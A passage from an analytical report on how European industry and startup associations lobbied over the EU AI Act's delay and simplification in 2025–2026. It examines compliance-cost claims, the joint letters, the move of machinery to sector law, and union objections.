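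LobbyControl lists the group among associations that claim to represent small businesses but get their money from large technology companies. It identifies the funders only as "US Big Tech in general". Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* reports that three members of the European Parliament filed complaints in 2022 about eight companies and lobby groups, including Allied for Startups, Google and CCIA. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also warned lawmakers about "shell organisations" that posed as representatives of startups, but it did not name any. As a rival of Allied for Startups, it had a reason to raise the matter.

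Allied for Startups (2026) has replied to a similar criticism about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. Corporate Europe Observatory had accused the group of lobbying against digital rights in the act. Allied for Startups rejected the claim and said it supported consumer protection. It argued that startups find complex rules harder to absorb than large companies do, and that many need targeted advertising to find customers. The reply did not address the group's funding.

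The public disclosures neither confirm nor refute LobbyControl's claim. Funding would not settle whose views the group represents either, because a startup that depends on Google's services may sincerely want what Google wants. Cases where the interests of large and small companies differ are more informative. In late 2024, Allied for Startups and CCIA Europe both signed eco's *Joint industry statement on the upcoming EDPB Opinion on data processing*, which asked privacy regulators to treat everyone who trains generative models alike, "regardless of size or nature". This was an odd request for Allied for Startups to support, because it usually wants lighter rules for startups. However, its *AI Act Committee vote*, from 2023, asked for a clearer chain of responsibilities in general-purpose AI, which would help downstream firms.

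### What compliance costs

DigitalEurope has cited the cost to small firms since 2022, but it has changed how it describes the source. In December 2022, it cited "some estimates" that one AI product could cost a 50-person company well over €300,000 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2022). By November 2023, it was attributing the figure to "the Commission's own data", citing page 153 of a study that supported the Commission's impact assessment. In its March 2026 letter on the AI omnibus, it put the cost at €319,000 to start and up to €150,000 a year thereafter.

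The think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote that study in 2021. They estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to run. The other requirements cost much less. In an article for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Helzer quotes €29,277 a year per AI system from the EU's assessment. The two annual amounts total about €101,000 for a company with one AI system, well below DigitalEurope's maximum.

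Most of the €319,000 is therefore probably the cost of building a quality management system from scratch. A company pays for that once, however many AI products it sells, and some companies already have such a system. Medical-device makers must have one under their own sector's law, and the AI Act lets them add to it. DigitalEurope quoted the €319,000 figure in 2026 on behalf of companies that included medical-device makers.

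The letter's higher figure, €600,000, comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to an American venture capital firm. According to DigitalEurope, the figure includes compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. But the Act lets the company with the recruitment product assess itself, so it would not need outside certification. Salaries are also not a one-off cost.

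DigitalEurope also wrote that the €600,000 means a 30–40% loss of profit for small and medium-sized companies. That would require an annual profit of €1.5m to €2m. A 50-person company with €10m in sales and a 10% margin would make €1m and lose 60% of it. The percentage does not apply to a startup that has yet to make a profit.

Like the German study, *European AI Standards*, the other estimates are forecasts, and they vary widely. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the annual cost of following the standards at €200,000 or more for small firms. The European AI Forum, to which the German AI Association belongs, wrote only that preparation for a high-risk system can cost "tens of thousands of euros".

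The figures support the claim that a small company with no quality system could spend several hundred thousand euros on its first high-risk product if it needs outside certification. They do not describe a typical small firm, which probably makes no high-risk systems. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance cited researchers who put the share at up to 58% under the original definition. That number appears to come from a study by the German initiative appliedAI, which classed 18% of the systems it examined as high-risk and could not classify another 40%.

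### Delay and simplification in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, the main small-firm groups all wanted more time for the high-risk duties. They disagreed about how much, for whom, and whether to change the duties as well.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made the narrowest request. Its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), proposed in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that enforcement against small and medium-sized firms wait until six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. Large companies would have kept the original deadline, and the duties on model makers would not have changed. Toffaletti wrote that standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards needed, and that only eight member states had clearly appointed authorities to supervise the market.

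The European AI Forum, an umbrella group for 13 national AI associations, has both small and large companies as members. In its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), the forum asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months and for changes to the law itself. It wanted to delete or clarify the duty to train staff in AI, and to stop requiring companies to register systems exempt from the high-risk rules. Under its proposals, products covered by existing safety laws would follow the AI rules through those laws, a change manufacturers also wanted. A startup that completed a sandbox would be presumed to comply.

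Allied for Startups had called for a pause on all new digital rules and complained in November 2025 that the Commission's package did not include one. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards and other tools were ready, or on a set date at the latest. This resembled the DIGITAL SME Alliance's idea but covered companies of every size. In its March 2026 paper, *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals*, Allied for Startups instead asked for "clear, fixed timelines" that companies could plan around. It also wanted relief for fast-growing companies that are too big to count as small or medium-sized.

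France Digitale, which represents French startups, found the AI omnibus generally beneficial and supported its easier terms for companies just above the usual size limit. SMEunited, which speaks for small businesses in every sector, welcomed the delay but saw no need to fully reopen the EU's privacy law, according to EUbusiness. In May 2026, ACT's *Ensuring the adoption of the AI and Digital Omnibus deliver real simplification* backed both omnibus proposals in the name of startups and small firms. ACT is an app developers' association which, according to LobbyControl, is funded by Apple and Amazon.

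## Manufacturers and US-headquartered companies in the revision of the Act

The larger associations began asking for a delay in mid-2025, several months before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. They all wanted more time for high-risk systems, but they disagreed about general-purpose models and later about which changes to the Act mattered most.

### The calls for delay in 2025

CCIA Europe made the broadest request. On 26 June 2025, as EU leaders met in Brussels, it urged them to "stop the clock" on the Act until the missing standards and guidance were ready. It wanted the pause to cover the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply on 2 August, but did not propose a new date.

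Three weeks earlier, DigitalEurope had made a narrower request in its *Digital simplification package* (2025), which proposed that each high-risk requirement apply 12 months after the publication of the relevant technical standard. It also proposed exempting models already on the market from the model rules, rather than postponing those rules. The exemption would last until a model's maker changed it enough to count as a new one, although the copyright duties would still apply from August 2027. Because the exemption had no end date, it was better than a pause for makers of existing models, but it did not help makers of new ones.

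BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (July 2025) asked for at least 24 more months for all high-risk systems and a grace period for the Code of Practice. One example came from the energy sector, where governments had until July 2026 to identify critical infrastructure operators, which left those companies one month to work out which of their AI systems were high-risk.

Some European companies wanted to delay the model rules too. On 3 July, about 50 business leaders asked for a two-year pause on the model rules and the high-risk rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy among the signatories. Airbus is a member of DigitalEurope, so at least one member asked for more than the association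 had.

The Commission refused a general grace period at that stage, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported, and the model rules took effect in August. In November, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties and to give providers of generative AI already on the market six more months to mark its output as AI-generated. The high-risk duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, or earlier if the Commission decided that standards and other tools were ready.

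This was close to DigitalEurope's original idea of tying deadlines to standards. But in its position paper of 16 February, *AI omnibus* (2026), the association asked for fixed dates, because a company's deadline would otherwise depend on the Commission's judgement. CCIA Europe, in its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and BDI, the German industry federation, made the same request.

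### Two letters on the AI omnibus

In their own papers, DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe both asked for a 12-month grace period for the Act's transparency rules, which require, among other things, that companies mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Guidance on how to do this was due only weeks before the rules applied. DigitalEurope wanted the grace period to cover more of these rules than CCIA Europe did.

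The main difference concerned regulated products. DigitalEurope wanted to move all of them from Section A to Section B of Annex I. CCIA Europe did not ask for this in January. It asked for the omnibus's easier terms for smaller companies to apply to companies of every size, arguing that a provider's size does not determine its system's risk. This is a fair point about risk, but the easier terms exist because small companies have fewer people to do the paperwork.

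The associations then recruited partners for joint letters to the lawmakers. DigitalEurope published its letter on 12 March 2026, and CCIA Europe, BSA, AmCham EU and others followed on 10 April with BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Subject | DigitalEurope's letter, 12 March | CCIA Europe and BSA's letter, 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 48 | 15 |
| Regulated products | Move them from Section A to Section B; the main request | Supports the Parliament's amendment to do this |
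| High-risk deadlines | Postpone them quickly through a separate proposal | Supports the fixed dates that the Parliament and the Council both wanted |
| Pace of the other changes | Warns against rushing | Wants a swift agreement |
| Labelling AI-generated content | No request | 12-month grace period, including for new systems and deepfakes |
| Registration | No request | Exempt listed systems that are not high-risk |
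| Data law | Align it with the AI Act and coordinate the two omnibus timetables | No request |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes | Not mentioned | Supports it, in line with existing guidelines |

DigitalEurope left labelling and registration out of the joint letter, although it had raised both in its own paper. This is probably because its co-signatories include associations for construction equipment, machine tools, medical imaging and trains, whose members make physical products. The April signatories mostly represent software and internet companies, and labelling is a more immediate problem for companies that run chatbots or image generators.

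Some of the other differences are due to timing. When DigitalEurope's group wrote, the Parliament had not yet voted, and a separate proposal could still have relieved the pressure to finish before August. The group's letter cited a precedent from 2025, when the Parliament approved a delay to sustainability rules less than two months after the Commission proposed it. By 10 April, the Parliament had already backed the move to Section B, so CCIA Europe's group risked little by supporting it.

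The carmakers' association ACEA is the only organisation on both lists. Cars were already in Section B, so ACEA was asking for other products to be treated the same way. It may also have been thinking of the machines in car factories, or of radio equipment, which was in Section A. The April letter would have helped carmakers that put generative AI into their vehicles.

BusinessEurope signed neither letter, but the German, Finnish and Swedish business federations signed DigitalEurope's, as did Bitkom. BusinessEurope had asked for a longer delay in 2025, so its absence is weak evidence of disagreement. It may have preferred to lobby separately, or its members may not all have agreed on the text.

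### A forklift and a tumour scanner

Under the 2024 Act, a forklift that uses AI to detect people in its path and apply the brakes was a Section A product, and so was software that looks for tumours on medical scans. For this example, the existing product law is assumed to require an outside inspection of each.

Their makers therefore needed an inspection body qualified under both the Act and the sector's own law. DigitalEurope's 2025 paper cited an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 inspection bodies for medical devices planned to apply for approval under the Act. A shortage of inspection bodies can keep a product off the market even if its maker has met every other requirement.

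Under Section B, the Commission writes equivalent requirements into the sector's law, and the usual inspectors and authorities check compliance. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that a machine maker should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

A dispute over regulated products nearly stopped the omnibus. Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that talks broke down over the issue in late April 2026 and that negotiators reached a deal only on the night of 6 May. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the listed high-risk uses.

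The revision moves machinery, including forklifts, to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

The tumour scanner stays in Section A, and the high-risk duties apply to it from 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical-device law and other sector laws already provide equal or better protection, and the AI Act's matching duties can then be limited. Under certain conditions, existing inspection bodies may assess high-risk AI for 18 months without full approval under the Act. That period ends in January 2028, half a year before the duties start, so it mainly helps companies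 that apply early.

In December 2025, the Commission had itself proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as part of a separate revision of health law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release of 7 May, called the deal a "major win" for manufacturers and a missed opportunity for medical technology. It said a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in its first year. That figure is too high, because the manufacturer will still have to meet similar AI requirements under machinery law. The saving comes from avoiding a second procedure.

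### Which requests succeeded

The associations got firm dates, but lawmakers rejected or reduced most of the other requests in the two letters and the associations' own papers.

| Request | Who asked | Result in the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe, BDI | Granted: December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Separate law for the delay | DigitalEurope's group; CCIA Europe if talks stalled | Rejected: the delay stayed in the omnibus |
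| All regulated products in Section B | DigitalEurope's group, later CCIA Europe's | Machinery only |
| 12-month grace period for labelling | CCIA Europe's group; DigitalEurope in its own paper | Four months, only for systems already on the market |
| No registration of listed systems that are not high-risk | CCIA Europe's group; DigitalEurope in its own paper | Rejected, but the form is shorter |
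| Small-company terms for all companies | CCIA Europe | Extended only to companies just above the usual size limit |

The associations got less time on labelling than the six months the Commission had proposed. Providers of older systems had to comply by 2 December 2026, and the rules applied to new systems from August. The requests that mattered most to CCIA Europe's partners were therefore less successful than those of the machine makers, although the April letter came later and responded to texts lawmakers had already drafted.

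DigitalEurope also had mixed success with a rule for older products. It wanted the Act's legally binding articles to state that once one unit of a high-risk system is on the market, later units of the same model are exempt too unless the design changes significantly. The 2026 law explains this in its preamble instead.

### The unions' objection on machinery

Trade unions opposed the move because machines can injure the people who work near them. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift whose system fails to recognise the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

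Ståhl and Romani object that machinery has no equivalent AI rules until the Commission writes them, and that nobody knows how complete they will be. The first objection is true, but the gap until August 2028 comes mostly from the general delay, which also postpones the high-risk duties for the tumour scanner until then. The original Act would have applied those duties to both products in August 2027.

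The second part of the objection is stronger. The Commission could miss its deadline or write weaker rules, although the law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The Commission must carry over the duty to keep logs, so the new rules should address the missing record in the forklift example. But the list of duties it must carry over does not include the Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems, such as the requirement that employers inform workers before introducing one. General workplace-safety law also has rules on informing workers, but they are not specific to AI.

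industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, argued in a letter to the Parliament's negotiator that the move was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. It also asked whether there was evidence that the existing arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on machine makers. The preamble to the 2026 law gives some support to both sides. One passage states that the AI Act complements product-safety laws "without duplicating them", while another accepts that its application alongside the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

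Industry replied that double regulation slows the use of AI in factories, an argument Hartmut Rauen of the German machine makers' association VDMA made in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. VDMA told lawmakers that at least the Machinery Regulation had to move to Section B, and that it would rather keep the original Act than accept a complicated compromise. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DigitalEurope's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), wrote that there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" of makers of machines and medical devices.

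A lack of recorded harm is not very reassuring when AI is only starting to take over safety functions. The claim of a heavy burden was also untested, since the duties had not yet applied and the cost figures were forecasts. The industry's better argument is about duplicate inspections, because it does not depend on whether AI in machines is safe.

According to Köver, the consumer organisation BEUC feared that the power to limit the Act's duties for other products would give the Commission a back door for deregulation. The Commission can use this power only if the overall level of protection does not fall, and either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. The Commission still judges first whether two sets of rules are equivalent.

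### Washington and European sovereignty

The associations had also taken different approaches to the US government. On 12 March 2025, CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups wrote to the Trump administration, asking it to "assertively engage foreign governments to deter adoption of detrimental AI policies". They criticised the EU's rules as highly prescriptive and warned that other countries might copy them, according to Stieffatre in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. The administration had already threatened tariffs over the enforcement of EU digital laws, so the groups were encouraging a government that was willing to pressure the EU.

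Two days later, DigitalEurope sent its own contribution to the US AI Action Plan. The *Response to the Request for Information* (2025) asked for common standards "whilst respecting existing regulatory frameworks" and proposed a joint EU-US council on critical technologies. It mentioned the AI Act only to note that the Act does not cover military uses. Its main complaint was that export controls on advanced AI chips, introduced by the previous US administration, treated EU countries unequally.

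DigitalEurope was preparing detailed criticism of the AI Act for Brussels at around this time, so its mild submission does not mean it was satisfied with the law. DigitalEurope did not ask a foreign government to press the EU to change the Act, which would have been awkward for an association whose national members work closely with European governments. CCIA, by contrast, is an American association and was lobbying its own government.

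DigitalEurope also campaigns for European technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, although its members include Apple, Google and Amazon. It reconciles the two by treating sovereignty mainly as Europe's ability to build technology. Its *A CEO call for Europe’s competitiveness and security*, from about September 2025, calls for Europe to lead in AI "whilst remaining engaged with global markets". It also calls for public investment and procurement that favour "trusted technology", and does not define this as technology from European-owned companies.

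The chief executives of SAP, Bosch, Nokia and Schneider Electric signed the declaration. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon did not, though the signatories include an American company, the medical-device maker ResMed. Individual signatures let DigitalEurope publish a strong statement without asking every member to support it.

This definition works when the subject is investment or less regulation, which American members can also support. It doesn't settle whether a government should choose a European cloud provider over Amazon. US-linked associations have been more direct. In July 2025, AmCham EU asked that simplification respect "technological openness", according to Agence Europe's *AmCham EU urges Commission to propose ‘omnibus’ digital simplification text*. When the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty, CCIA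 Europe called the Act discriminatory. Eight days after the package came out, DigitalEurope cited it in a letter as a reason to simplify data law, but took no position on the cloud proposal.

### AI training and the data omnibus

The 11 June letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026), concerned the data omnibus. In May, CCIA Europe, BSA and their partners had sent the member states a letter on the same proposal, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*. Both letters asked for clearer rules on using personal data to develop AI.

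The Commission had proposed to confirm that companies may rely on "legitimate interest" for this. EU privacy law lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The May letter asked governments to keep the Commission's privacy amendments, after the Council's draft had deleted some of the main ones. It also warned against wording that would restrict future uses of AI. DigitalEurope's group asked governments more generally to clarify the legal grounds for training, developing and applying AI.

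The two groups therefore wanted nearly the same thing on AI training. Large model makers have an interest in easier access to training data, and so do medical device manufacturers that train their software on patients' scans. Both groups also told the Council to take more time, although they had disagreed about how fast to move on the AI omnibus.

The coalitions still did not merge. The May letter has 22 signatories and the June letter 31, but only three organisations signed both: the French association AFNUM, MedTech Europe and Technology Ireland. The AI omnibus letters had only one signatory in common. DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe signed separately, as they had before 2025, and BusinessEurope signed neither letter. As of June, the Parliament had until February 2027 to adopt its position, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does.
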